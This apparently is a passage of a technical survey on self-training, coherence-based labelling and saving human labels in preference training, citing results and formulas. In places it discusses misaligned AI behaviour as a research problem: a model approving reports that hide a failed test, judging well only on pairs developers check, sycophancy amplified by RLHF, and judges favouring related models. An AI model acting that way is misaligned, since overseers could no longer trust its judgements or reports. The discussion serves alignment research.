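How much unused knowledge a model has is a question for experiments. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it by comparing a model's answers before and after the model selects among them. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average quality of a policy's answers, and let $\pi_w$ be the same policy after reweighting each answer according to the model's own verdict on it. The generation-verification gap is

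$$\text{gap}=J(\pi_w)-J(\pi)$$

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and, when judging its own answers, accepts 70% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 28 correct and 18 wrong, so 61% of the accepted answers are correct, 21 percentage points more than among all its answers. If it accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, this gap would be zero.

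Song and colleagues had each model write 128 answers to every question and judge each answer once. They kept the answers that scored above a threshold and compared their accuracy with that of the full set. The models judged in several ways, such as giving a probability that an answer was correct, or reasoning in writing before giving a score. The models had not yet gone through alignment training, and the tasks had known answers.

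The gap is more informative than the rise in accuracy after training, because training can also teach a model to format its answers as the test expects. This is why two of the models improved by more than their gap in the first round on school mathematics problems.

The size of the gap depended on the model and the task. Small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama 2 7B had no positive gap on mathematics under almost all judging methods. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pretraining compute when the judging method was reliable. The gap widened with a stronger judge and narrowed with a stronger answering model, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot.

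On trivia questions, selecting among a model's own answers improved accuracy by less than one percentage point for every size of Qwen-2, although the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that hasn't learned who won a match can't check whether a stated winner is right. Qwen-2 72B solved only 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles, but selecting among its answers raised accuracy by 17 points. The gain was about zero for the smaller Qwen-2 models, even though a sudoku solution is easy to check in principle.

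Judging whether a reply is kind or honest may be easier than writing one that is, or it may be just as hard. A model that has read many arguments about tact may recognise a tactless reply that it would itself have written, as the largest model recognised wrong sudoku grids. But if the right answer depends on a fact about a particular group of users that the model never learned, judging is as hard as answering.

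The gap also shrinks as a model trains on answers it has generated and selected itself. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters this way on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. This may be partly because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, which then disappeared from later rounds.

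Asking a model to judge answers in more than one way can draw out more of its knowledge. For Qwen-2 72B, three ways of judging gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points. This is compatible with the information limit, because all three verdicts came from the same model and drew on different parts of its knowledge.

### How much selection can gain

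A simple formula relates the accuracy of a judge to the improvement it can bring. Suppose a model writes $N$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one its judge scores highest. Put both true quality $G$ and the judge's score $P$ on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. Then

$$G=rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $P$. The judge chooses by $P$ alone, so the $Z$ of the chosen answer still averages zero. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore

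$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}]=r\,\mathbb{E}[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)]$$

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give this proof and confirm the formula by simulation. The expected maximum of 16 standard normals is about 1.77, so a judge with $r=0.5$ gains about 0.88 standard deviations. That lifts the answer from average quality to about the 81st percentile. The common approximation $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ puts this maximum at 2.35, which would overstate the gain by a third.

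Under the same assumptions, a judge with correlation $r$ gives the correct preference label for two random answers with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(r)/\pi$, which is 67% at $r=0.5$ and 78% at $r=0.77$. The table gives the gain in standard deviations.

| Answers to choose from | Judge right on 67% of pairs | Judge right on 78% of pairs | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 1.03 |
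| 16 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.93 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 2.50 | 3.24 |

A more accurate judge greatly reduces the number of answers needed for the same gain. Choosing among 16 answers with the judge that is right on 78% of pairs gains as much as choosing among nearly 200 with the weaker judge.

The formula also explains why the gains shrink from round to round. If a model learns to produce its selected answers perfectly and the judge stays the same, two rounds of choosing the best of 16 equal one round of choosing the best of 256, and three rounds equal choosing the best of 4,096. At $r=0.5$, the first round gains 0.88, the second adds 0.53 and the third adds about 0.4, for a total of about 1.8. Song and colleagues' mathematics loops stopped improving sooner than this, perhaps because drawing more samples from a real model doesn't keep producing better answers, as it would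 with a normal distribution.

The assumption of joint normality matters because selection depends on the few highest-scoring answers, whereas correlation describes all of them. Reddy M and Karmakar tested a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 on computer programs whose quality they could check by running them. At 4,096 candidates, it achieved 0.32 of a perfect judge's gain, where the formula predicts half. In another test, language models with a correlation of 0.12 achieved 0.74 of a perfect judge's gain at 32 candidates, because they were good at picking out the best programs even though they scored the rest inaccurately. The formula also predicts that more candidates always help, but in the researchers' simplest experiment the true quality of the chosen program peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell, while its score from the judge kept rising.

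### Reasoning models trained on their own verdicts

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, June 2026) compared a self-training loop with the same training on correct labels. In the loop, the model received only prompts, and it wrote and judged the answers itself. The tasks were logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, where the solver has to work out who is who from their statements. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three islanders and tested them on puzzles with up to eight.

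For each puzzle, the model wrote eight answers and judged each one 16 times. An answer counted as correct if a large enough share of the verdicts accepted it, and as wrong if a large enough share rejected it. The researchers discarded the rest. The correct and wrong answers formed preference pairs for DPO. In a second version, the model criticised its answer and rewrote it, and each pair consisted of a rejected attempt and the accepted revision that followed. For comparison, the researchers labelled answers using the known solutions. The table gives accuracy on the test puzzles after one round.

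| Source of the labels | 1B model | 4B model | 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| The model's own verdicts | 8.4% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Its own verdicts, with revision | 7.8% | 42.2% | 52.8% |
| The correct solutions | 12.5% | 46.6% | 53.6% |

With revision, the 12B model got 87% of the improvement that correct labels gave, and the 4B model got 72%. The figures for the model's own verdicts are slightly inflated, because they come from the best of four cut-offs for accepting an answer. For the 1B model, the other three cut-offs lowered accuracy.

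More rounds brought the 4B model to 44.1%, and moving from easy puzzles to harder ones brought it to 44.8%. With correct labels for the same sequence of puzzles, it reached 53.3%. It also reached 53.3% when it trained on its own labels for the easy puzzles and on correct labels only for the harder ones, so its own labels worked as well as correct ones in the first stage. When the correct labels came first and its own came second, it reached at most 48.0%.

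Most of the improvement came from the model more reliably solving puzzles it could already solve occasionally. After three rounds, the 4B model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

Training on a model's own verdicts seems to help more as the model's ability grows, but the evidence doesn't establish a minimum ability. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles before its verdicts are useful enough to train on. Their Gemma models started at 8%, 31% and 48%, so a threshold could lie anywhere between the first two. A Qwen model that started at 17% still gained two percentage points, compared with 13 when trained on correct labels.

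The models' verdicts support this. On 100 of their own answers, half of them correct, the 1B model's verdicts were right 51% of the time and the 4B model's 55%. After one round of training, the figures were 57% and 72%. The 4B model became a much better judge of its own work, although part of the rise may come from familiarity with the puzzles, which were from the training set. Revision also depended on ability. In one step, the 4B model corrected 27 of 100 answers and made 12 correct ones wrong, while the 1B model introduced nearly as many errors as it fixed.

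Results on logic puzzles are only partial evidence about preferences. A puzzle's statements fully determine its solution, so the information limit doesn't get in the way and the model only has to reason well enough. A request for advice doesn't determine which reply people would prefer, and careful reasoning can't supply a missing fact about them. Puzzle solvers can also test an answer for contradictions, but that test may not help them choose between two considerate replies, because both can be consistent. When Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on more open-ended problems, including proofs and scientific questions, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose only from 75.8% to 77.4%. They suspect that the model couldn't distinguish sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning, but they couldn't separate this from other causes.

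Preferences may in one respect be an easier case than logic puzzles about islanders who lie. Pretraining data contains far more about politeness, honesty and helpfulness than about such puzzles, so models may have more unused knowledge about preferences to bring out.

### Labels that predict one another

All the methods so far judge each answer or pair separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues instead chose the labels for a whole dataset together, looking for a set of labels that predict one another and don't contradict. They call the method internal coherence maximisation. It starts from a pretrained model with no alignment training and uses no human labels. For labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$ on examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the score is

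$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all the other labelled examples})-(\text{number of contradictions})$$

The first part is high if the model can easily predict each label when shown all the other labelled examples. The second part penalises contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the examples are four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that working code is more harmless than code that cheats its tests, and the reverse of each. If the labels favour honesty and working code, each label is easy to predict from the others. If they favour honesty and cheating, they are hard to predict from one another because they follow no common idea. Labelling all four claims true would also make every label easy to predict, but it would contradict itself on both comparisons. When the researchers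 removed the check for contradictions, the search on preference data nearly always ended by giving every claim the same label.

The method can't try every combination of labels, so it searches step by step. It begins with a few random labels, usually eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To help it escape a poor early set of labels, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search goes on.

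The preference data consisted of pairs of answers from Alpaca, a public dataset, and the test labels were the majority verdicts of four people. Asked directly which answer was better, the pretrained Llama model was right about 50% of the time. After fine-tuning on its own labels, selected for coherence, it was right on 68.0% of pairs. Fine-tuning on human labels, with one person labelling each pair, gave 65.5%, and fine-tuning on labels from GPT-4o gave 65.2%. With 933 test pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the lead over human labels is modest. But the model clearly contained much more information about helpful and harmless answers than direct questions revealed. The researchers did not train a model on majority verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how the method compares with more careful human labelling.

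A larger test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production labels, which are probably more careful. The researchers trained one reward model on 5,000 pairs labelled for coherence and others on human labels. On a public benchmark, the coherence-trained model scored 6% higher than the one trained on 512 human labels, but lower on average than the one trained on 5,000. On two of the hardest parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, training on coherence labels worked slightly better than training on the full set of human labels.

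The researchers then trained two assistants by reinforcement learning, one with each kind of reward model. The two matched on average when scored by a reward model from Anthropic's production system. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. People still had to state the aim, which was to be more helpful, harmless and honest. Wen and colleagues add that people would also need to check that a model interprets such a principle as its writers intended.

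The method may help more on tasks that people judge badly. Shown one blog post by a man and one by a woman, people correctly picked the man's 60% of the time. A model trained on coherence labels was right about 80% of the time, the same as one trained on correct labels. The task didn't involve preferences, but the result shows that a model can hold knowledge that its human labellers couldn't have passed on.

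### Why agreement among labels can mislead

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation of why such methods work. They define coherence as the joint log-probability of all the answers, which the model computes by scoring each answer given those before it. Maximising coherence favours sets of answers that the pretrained model can describe compactly. They prove that, among methods that favour compact descriptions, the best worst-case guarantee comes from using the prior closest to the process that generates the right answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available, and write that the supervision is "already embedded in the pretrained prior". The guarantee is weak if that prior is a poor guide to what people want.

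Their measure differs slightly from the one Wen and colleagues used, and the difference can matter. Suppose a model gives probability 0.7 to labelling both of two examples by honesty and 0.3 to labelling both by flattery. Under either scheme, one label predicts the other with certainty, so a score based on mutual prediction rates the schemes equally. A score based on joint probability favours honesty, but it would favour flattery if the two probabilities were reversed.

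The pattern most noticeable to a model may also be the wrong one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this with datasets built for the purpose. One pairs correct and incorrect mathematical solutions and attaches a distracting feature, such as a character who agrees with the solution, to one of each pair at random. In another, the prompt asks whether political statements are factually correct, but their political leaning is easier to notice. Most of the methods tested picked up the more noticeable feature instead of the one the prompt asked for.

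Two further tests used unbalanced data and questions with no definite answer. Developers who don't know the right labels can't ensure equal numbers of good and bad examples, and in a search for malicious code nearly all the examples may be harmless. When a question has no definite answer, a good method should express little confidence. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several predictors, or adding correct labels from an easier task, helped only partly.

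Canavan and colleagues used a method that takes less compute instead of running the search for coherent labels. In this method, which earlier work had found to be about as accurate, a model repeatedly relabels examples in light of its previous labels. They did not use preference data, but it also has distracting features, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user, and labels based on any of these could predict one another well.

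### Starting from a misaligned model

A harder case is a model that starts out with bad aims. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* raises the open question of whether consistency training can "train away adversarial, misaligned initialization". In its learning theory agenda, the institute asks the same about models whose weights are themselves "adversarial to human values".

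Wen and colleagues ran their search on a task about common misconceptions, starting with labels that were all wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately. The search could replace the bad labels because the underlying model could still reliably tell true claims from false ones. This experiment comes close to the question but doesn't answer it, because a misaligned model might lack that ability.

Whether a search for coherence can correct a model's labels probably depends on how far the misalignment extends. Suppose a model usually judges honesty well but approves of reports that hide a failed test. Its other labels then predict that hiding a failure is dishonest, and the search could correct the exception. If the model approves of concealment in every setting, the bad labels predict one another just as well as good ones would, so coherence gives no basis for rejecting them. A model could also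 have learned to judge well on the kinds of pairs that developers check and badly on others, and its labels might then contain no contradiction that a simple rule could detect.

AISI raises a related difficulty with using these checks on long tasks. On short problems, developers can list the questions whose answers have to agree, such as a comparison and its reverse. On a long task, the model would have to find those questions itself, and it is unknown whether consistency on any fixed set of questions guarantees consistency overall. Developers can avoid part of the problem by using the pretrained model, as Wen and colleagues did, since later training cannot have distorted its judgement. But they would lose anything later training had taught the model about people's preferences that its pretraining text did not contain.

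## How partial alignment reduces the human labels needed

A partly aligned model can make each human label more useful, even if it can't supply every label. People could compare answers from that model instead of a worse one, or check only the labels it has probably got wrong. Tao and Li reduced the number of human labels needed by training a small model on people's labels for some pairs of answers, then using it to label the rest.

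### Policy coverage

Preference labels can't favour good answers that never appear in the pairs, so policy coverage affects how much people's labels can teach. For a policy $\pi$ and the best policy $\pi^*$, the *coverage coefficient* is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi^*\mid\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient equals 1 when the two policies are the same and rises as $\pi$ gives less probability to the answers $\pi^*$ gives most often, so a lower coefficient means better coverage. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the best policy, $\pi^*$, gives the good one 90% of the time. If $\pi$ gives it 30% of the time, the coefficient is $0.9\times(0.9/0.3)+0.1\times(0.1/0.7)\approx2.7$. If $\pi$ gives it only 1% of the time, the coefficient is about 81.

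Huang and colleagues' 2025 study of imperfect reward models builds on an earlier guarantee that links this coefficient to the number of labels. If people label $n$ pairs of answers from $\pi$, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}/\sqrt n$. The number of labels needed to keep that limit fixed therefore grows with the square of the coefficient, so the second policy in the example would need about 900 times as many labels as the first.

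Collecting labels on a better policy's answers would therefore help if better policies also have better coverage. Without the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, better policies may not have better coverage. For example, if two answers are almost equally good, a policy that always writes the slightly worse one gets nearly perfect reward, but its samples never include the best answer. With the penalty, the best policy spreads its probability over both answers, so a policy that always writes the same one is no longer close to the best.

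Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then under their assumptions

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi^*\mid\pi)\le1+\kappa\,\frac{J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi)}{\beta},\qquad \kappa=\frac{(a-1)^2}{a-1-\log a},\qquad a=e^{2R/\beta}$$

where $J_\beta$ is the value of the training objective. To see why, write $u$ for the ratio $\pi^*/\pi$, which averages 1 over the answers that $\pi$ gives. The value gap divided by $\beta$ is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which equals the average of $u-1-\log u$. The coverage coefficient minus 1 is the average of $(u-1)^2$. The second quantity can be at most $\kappa$ times the first, because $(u-1)^2/(u-1-\log u)$ increases with $u$, and $u$ can't exceed $a$. This last limit holds because the method considers only policies that change each answer's reference probability by a factor of at most $e^{R/\beta}$.

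With $R=1$ and $\beta=1$, $\kappa$ is about 9.3. The coverage coefficient is then at most about 1.9 when the value gap is 0.1, and at most about 5.7 when the gap is 0.5. The second bound adds little, because the coefficient can't exceed $a$, about 7.4, for any gap.

With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting for DPO, $\kappa$ is about $5\times10^8$. Guaranteeing a coefficient of 2 would then require a value gap as small as $2\times10^{-10}$. The result gives a reason to expect better coverage from a better-aligned model, but it guarantees almost nothing at realistic settings.

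### Collecting labels on a better model's answers

Huang and colleagues use this idea in transfer policy optimisation. The method starts with several source models of unknown quality. Each can be a reward model or a language model whose log-ratios are used as rewards. Each also has a source policy, the best policy according to its rewards.

At each step, the method selects a policy to answer a prompt, the reference policy writes a second answer, and a person labels the pair. Some steps follow an ordinary learning method as a safeguard. On the other steps, the method selects the policy with the highest estimated value. Each source policy's estimate includes a bonus that shrinks as people label more of its answers, so the method also tries policies with few labels. Another candidate is a policy trained on all the labels collected so far. It keeps improving while the source policies stay the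 same, so it should eventually overtake them.

The source models help most at the start. This early stage lasts for about $W^2/\Delta^2$ labels, ignoring constants, where $W$ is the number of sources and $\Delta$ is the value gap of the best one. With four sources, that is 1,600 labels for a gap of 0.1 and 6,400 for a gap of 0.05, so a better-aligned source stays useful for longer. In the later stage, the method's total shortfall should eventually grow only with the square root of the number of labels, however many policies it has to search. But this guarantee depends on $\kappa$, and at $\beta=0.1$ it would take more than $10^{19}$ labels to apply, even if the other factors are about 1.

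Because a person labels every pair, a badly aligned source model may waste labels on pairs that reveal little, but it can't directly train the policy on the wrong preferences. This makes the method safer than training on AI feedback, but it also limits how many labels the method can save, since the model never replaces a human label.

In small experiments, the researchers trained T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters, to summarise news articles, and simulated the human labels with a reward model. Their simplified method selected policies by how often each policy's answers beat those of the policy in training. The sources were two automatic measures of similarity to expert-written summaries and the log-probabilities of two larger T5 models.

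After three rounds of DPO, the resulting policy won 54.0% (±1.2 percentage points) of comparisons against one trained the same way but without source models. It won 53.3% against a policy that used only the worst source and 50.6% against one that used only the best. The method therefore did about as well as if the researchers had known in advance which source was best. By the third round, it had stopped using the sources. The gain is modest, and the results don't show how many labels the method would save with real people or larger models.

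### Correcting the labels most likely to be wrong

A model can save more human work if it labels every pair and people correct only the doubtful cases. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with GPT-4o on two public datasets, one of 161,000 pairs of answers in conversations and one of 93,000 pairs of summaries.

GPT-4o first labels the pairs using a description of the task and the criteria for a good answer. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and then use it to look for mistakes in them. For each pair, they subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score. A large positive difference means the label fits a pattern found in many other labels, and such labels are usually right. A difference near zero means the reward model has found no clear pattern, and a negative difference means the label goes against the pattern. The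 researchers automatically reverse the labels with the most negative differences and ask people to label the pairs with the next lowest differences.

The researchers then trained a new reward model on the human labels, each counted four times, and on GPT-4o's labels from the more reliable part of the ranking. The new model ranked the pairs again, and people labeled another batch. The researchers ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

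Human labels for 6% of the conversation dataset (about 9,700 pairs) raised accuracy on held-out pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries, human labels for 7% of the dataset raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then trained 3-billion-parameter students with DPO on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a student's answers over those of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

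| Labels used for training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o's labels, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o's labels, with people labelling targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With about 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.8 percentage points. The lead over full human labelling is therefore small, and differences between training runs could explain some of it.

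Labelling 6% of pairs can directly correct at most 6% of the labels, yet accuracy on conversations rose by 15 percentage points. The reward model must have applied much of what it learned from the corrections to other pairs. In a separate test that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy on conversations only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Adding human labels without giving them extra weight or leaving out doubtful model labels gave 75.8%. The full method, which did both, reached 87.7%. So the human labels were necessary, but they had little effect until the researchers kept the model's mistakes from outweighing them.

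The 6–7% figure probably overstates the saving, because the researchers collected no new human labels. They trained a reward model on all of the datasets' existing labels, then reversed the 25% of conversation labels and 20% of summary labels that conflicted with its scores. The resulting labels served as both the "human" corrections and the standard for measuring accuracy.

Xu and colleagues did this because the original labels contained many mistakes, and students trained on the altered labels performed better. But the alteration means even a small sample of the labels reflects what a reward model learned from the whole dataset. It also makes the labels follow patterns that another reward model can easily learn. Labels collected directly from people would be noisier, and 6% of them might achieve much less.

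### Choosing what to send to people

Targeted labelling depends on being able to tell which labels are doubtful. If GPT-4o makes a mistake consistently, the reward model can learn it as a reliable pattern, and people would then never see the pairs it affects. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that a comparison may seem informative about what people want when it mostly reflects the judge's bias. Its method estimates human preferences and the judge's bias together, and favours comparisons that are still informative after allowing for the bias. But the paper shows that errors in modelling the bias can make the method worse than the simpler one it was meant to improve.

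Careful selection may not help, even without a biased judge. *Active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses the examples for people to label, has a mixed record. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection on TikTok, reviews earlier work and notes that such methods frequently fail to beat random selection, often because of the examples available to choose from. Developers should therefore compare any targeting method with random selection on their own data, as Xu and colleagues did.

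Developers can also use a person's decision about one difficult case to guide the labels on many similar cases. For each new pair, the pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) finds similar human-labelled pairs and adds them to the labelling prompt as examples. Several models then judge the new pair, and the pipeline combines their judgments.

Some systems send doubtful cases to a stronger model instead. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* proposes using a fast reward model for most answers and a slower, more capable judge when the reward model is unsure. This saves computation and may correct mistakes caused by weak reasoning, but it can't supply information about people that neither model has.

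When developers send a case to a person, they have to decide how much to spend on labelling it. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats preference labels as a middle option, more informative than a model's guess and cheaper than an exact label. An exact label might be an expert's verdict on whether a medical answer is correct. The paper also derives the best way to divide a fixed budget. When ordinary labellers often make the same mistake as the model, a few expert labels could be more useful than many ordinary ones.

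### The limit on savings in measurement

Developers also need human labels to measure how good the trained model is, and a model judge usually reduces this need much less. If they want to know what share of the model's answers are good, a judge can rate every answer cheaply, but any bias in its ratings will carry over into the result.

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects this by also having people rate a small random sample of the answers. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's average rating over all answers and adds the average human rating minus the judge's average rating on the sample. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of all answers. If it accepts 82% of the sample and people accept 75% of the same sample, the corrected estimate is $80-7=73\%$.

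Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed how much this correction can save. They considered ratings that are either right or wrong, random samples, and methods that don't use the content of the prompts. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the true ones, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels by more than a factor of

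$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

They then proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge's ratings are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are good. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it rates.

Suppose a model gives 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, and the judge rejects all 10 bad answers and 10 of the good ones. The judge is right on 90 of the 100 answers, but only half of its rejections are correct. The squared correlation is 0.44, so a measurement that would otherwise need 1,000 human labels still needs about 560. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would also be right 90% of the time but would save no labels, because its ratings don't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

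If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit on the saving in human labels rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. This could happen where checking an answer is much easier than writing one, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. In the 2024 experiments, which used right-or-wrong ratings on a multiple-choice test and a chat benchmark, the best possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

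If a judge is weaker than the students it scores, its uncorrected scores can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a labeller is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. Two students keep all its correct answers, but one fixes half of its mistakes and the other fixes all of them, so their true scores are 90% and 100%. The labeller would score them at 90% and 80%, because it counts every fixed mistake as an error, which makes it a poor judge of whether a student has surpassed it.

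The theorem also applies to human judges. If crowdworkers are right no more often than the model they evaluate, even an unlimited number of their labels can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

### Why training can save more than measurement

Extra labels can make up for a judge's random errors in training, as the earlier calculation showed, because training only has to push the policy in the right direction. They can't do this in measurement, which has to produce an accurate number. Suppose people prefer model A's answers to model B's 60% of the time, and a judge reverses their verdict at random on a quarter of pairs. The judge will prefer A's answers $0.6\times0.75+0.4\times0.25=55\%$ of the time, and more ratings from it would not correct this figure.

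In training, a reward model can also use the content of the pairs, so it can apply what it learns from one correction to similar pairs. The methods covered by the theorem use only the ratings, and they must be unbiased whatever errors the judge makes. Training can tolerate some bias if the resulting policy is still good.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much label error reward models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters can tolerate. The reward signal halved when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong. The earlier calculation for random errors gives a quarter, which is within that range. But accuracy on pairs hardly changed as the signal weakened, so developers relying on the usual accuracy test would not have noticed their reward model getting worse.

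Developers can also correct for bias in AI labels during training. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats these labels as biased observations of human preferences and combines them with human labels to remove the bias. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators and reports results that match or exceed those from training entirely on human labels. Such corrections may catch consistent mistakes that targeted labelling would miss. But developers need human labels to estimate the bias, so the saving again probably depends on how closely the model's labels match people's.

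When people check only the most doubtful pairs, their labels can't be used directly to estimate the model's error rate across the whole dataset. If they reverse 60% of the labels they check, the model may have mislabelled a smaller share of the dataset. To estimate the overall error rate, developers need a separate random sample or a method that accounts for how they chose the pairs.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method of the second kind. The researchers used it to measure how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. Even with help from three cheaper models, they needed about 1,970 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range of 7 percentage points. That would be a small addition to a training set of 161,000 human labels, but it is about a fifth of the 9,700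 that targeted labelling used.

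## Errors that more model labels do not remove

A *systematic error* is one that recurs on a recognisable kind of answer. For example, a model might label pairs of answers accurately, except that it always prefers the more flattering answer. If the more flattering answer is the worse one in 20% of pairs, 80% of the labels are right. If the mistakes were random, about 2.8 times as many labels would make up for them. Extra labels don't correct this systematic error, because about 20% of them favour flattery over quality however many are collected. No label on such a pair favours the better answer, so the model trained on them never gets any evidence that flattery is a mistake.

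A more capable student learns the labeller's mistake more exactly. Suppose a student detects the flattery in 60% of these pairs, repeats the labeller's mistake there, and judges the rest of them correctly. It also gets 10% of all other pairs wrong through lack of ability, so its overall error rate is $0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.1=20\%$. A better student detects the flattery in 95% of these pairs and gets only 2% of the others wrong, for an error rate of $0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.02=20.6\%$. The better student agrees with the labeller on 97% of pairs, compared with 84% for the other student, but it is slightly less accurate because it repeats the labeller's consistent mistake more often, which outweighs the drop in its own scattered mistakes.

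### How training enlarges a small bias

A labeller may lean only slightly towards flattery, and training can still turn this into a strong habit. The exact solution to the training objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Write $\lambda=1/\beta$ for how hard training pushes, and let $f$ be 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other. On a given prompt, differentiating the average of $f$ gives

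$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[f]=\mathrm{Cov}(f,r)=p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{flattering}}-\bar r_{\text{other}})$$

where $p$ is the current share of flattering answers and $\bar r$ is the average reward of each kind. The share grows whenever flattering answers have the higher average reward, whatever the reason. A labeller that was indifferent to flattery but liked long answers would still encourage flattery if flattering answers tended to be longer.

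*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier work had observed models flattering more after preference training, but had not fully traced how biased comparisons affect the learned reward and, through it, the policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes formal work on this mechanism, in which a covariance like the one above determines the direction of the change.

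For example, suppose 20% of the reference policy's answers flatter the user and the answers are otherwise equally good. If the labeller prefers the flattering answer 62% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives flattery a reward advantage of 0.5. After training, the policy flatters the user in 29% of its answers at $\beta=1$ and in 97% at $\beta=0.1$.

Human labels can also reward flattery. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites an analysis of existing human labels which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. It also cites evidence that flattery tends to increase with model size, as one would expect if larger models learn the preference in the labels more exactly.

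### What model judges overrate

Researchers can measure a judge's bias by adding one feature to an answer and comparing how often people and models prefer the altered version. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports such tests for length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Reward models differed most from people on vagueness and jargon, with gaps of more than 50%. The gap was only about 15% for structured formatting, which people also like. Language models used as judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also favoured the altered answers more strongly than people did, especially vague or flattering ones.

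Developers can correct a bias once they have identified it, as Chen and colleagues did with the length penalty in DICE. But a length penalty doesn't correct vagueness, and developers have to suspect a bias before they can test for it.

Judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine models to mark other models' answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured accuracy and similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was due to accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for it.

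In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had done better on the multiple-choice questions (51% to 41%). A judge will probably mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself, so it could favour a related model without recognising a familiar style.

### Mistakes that models share

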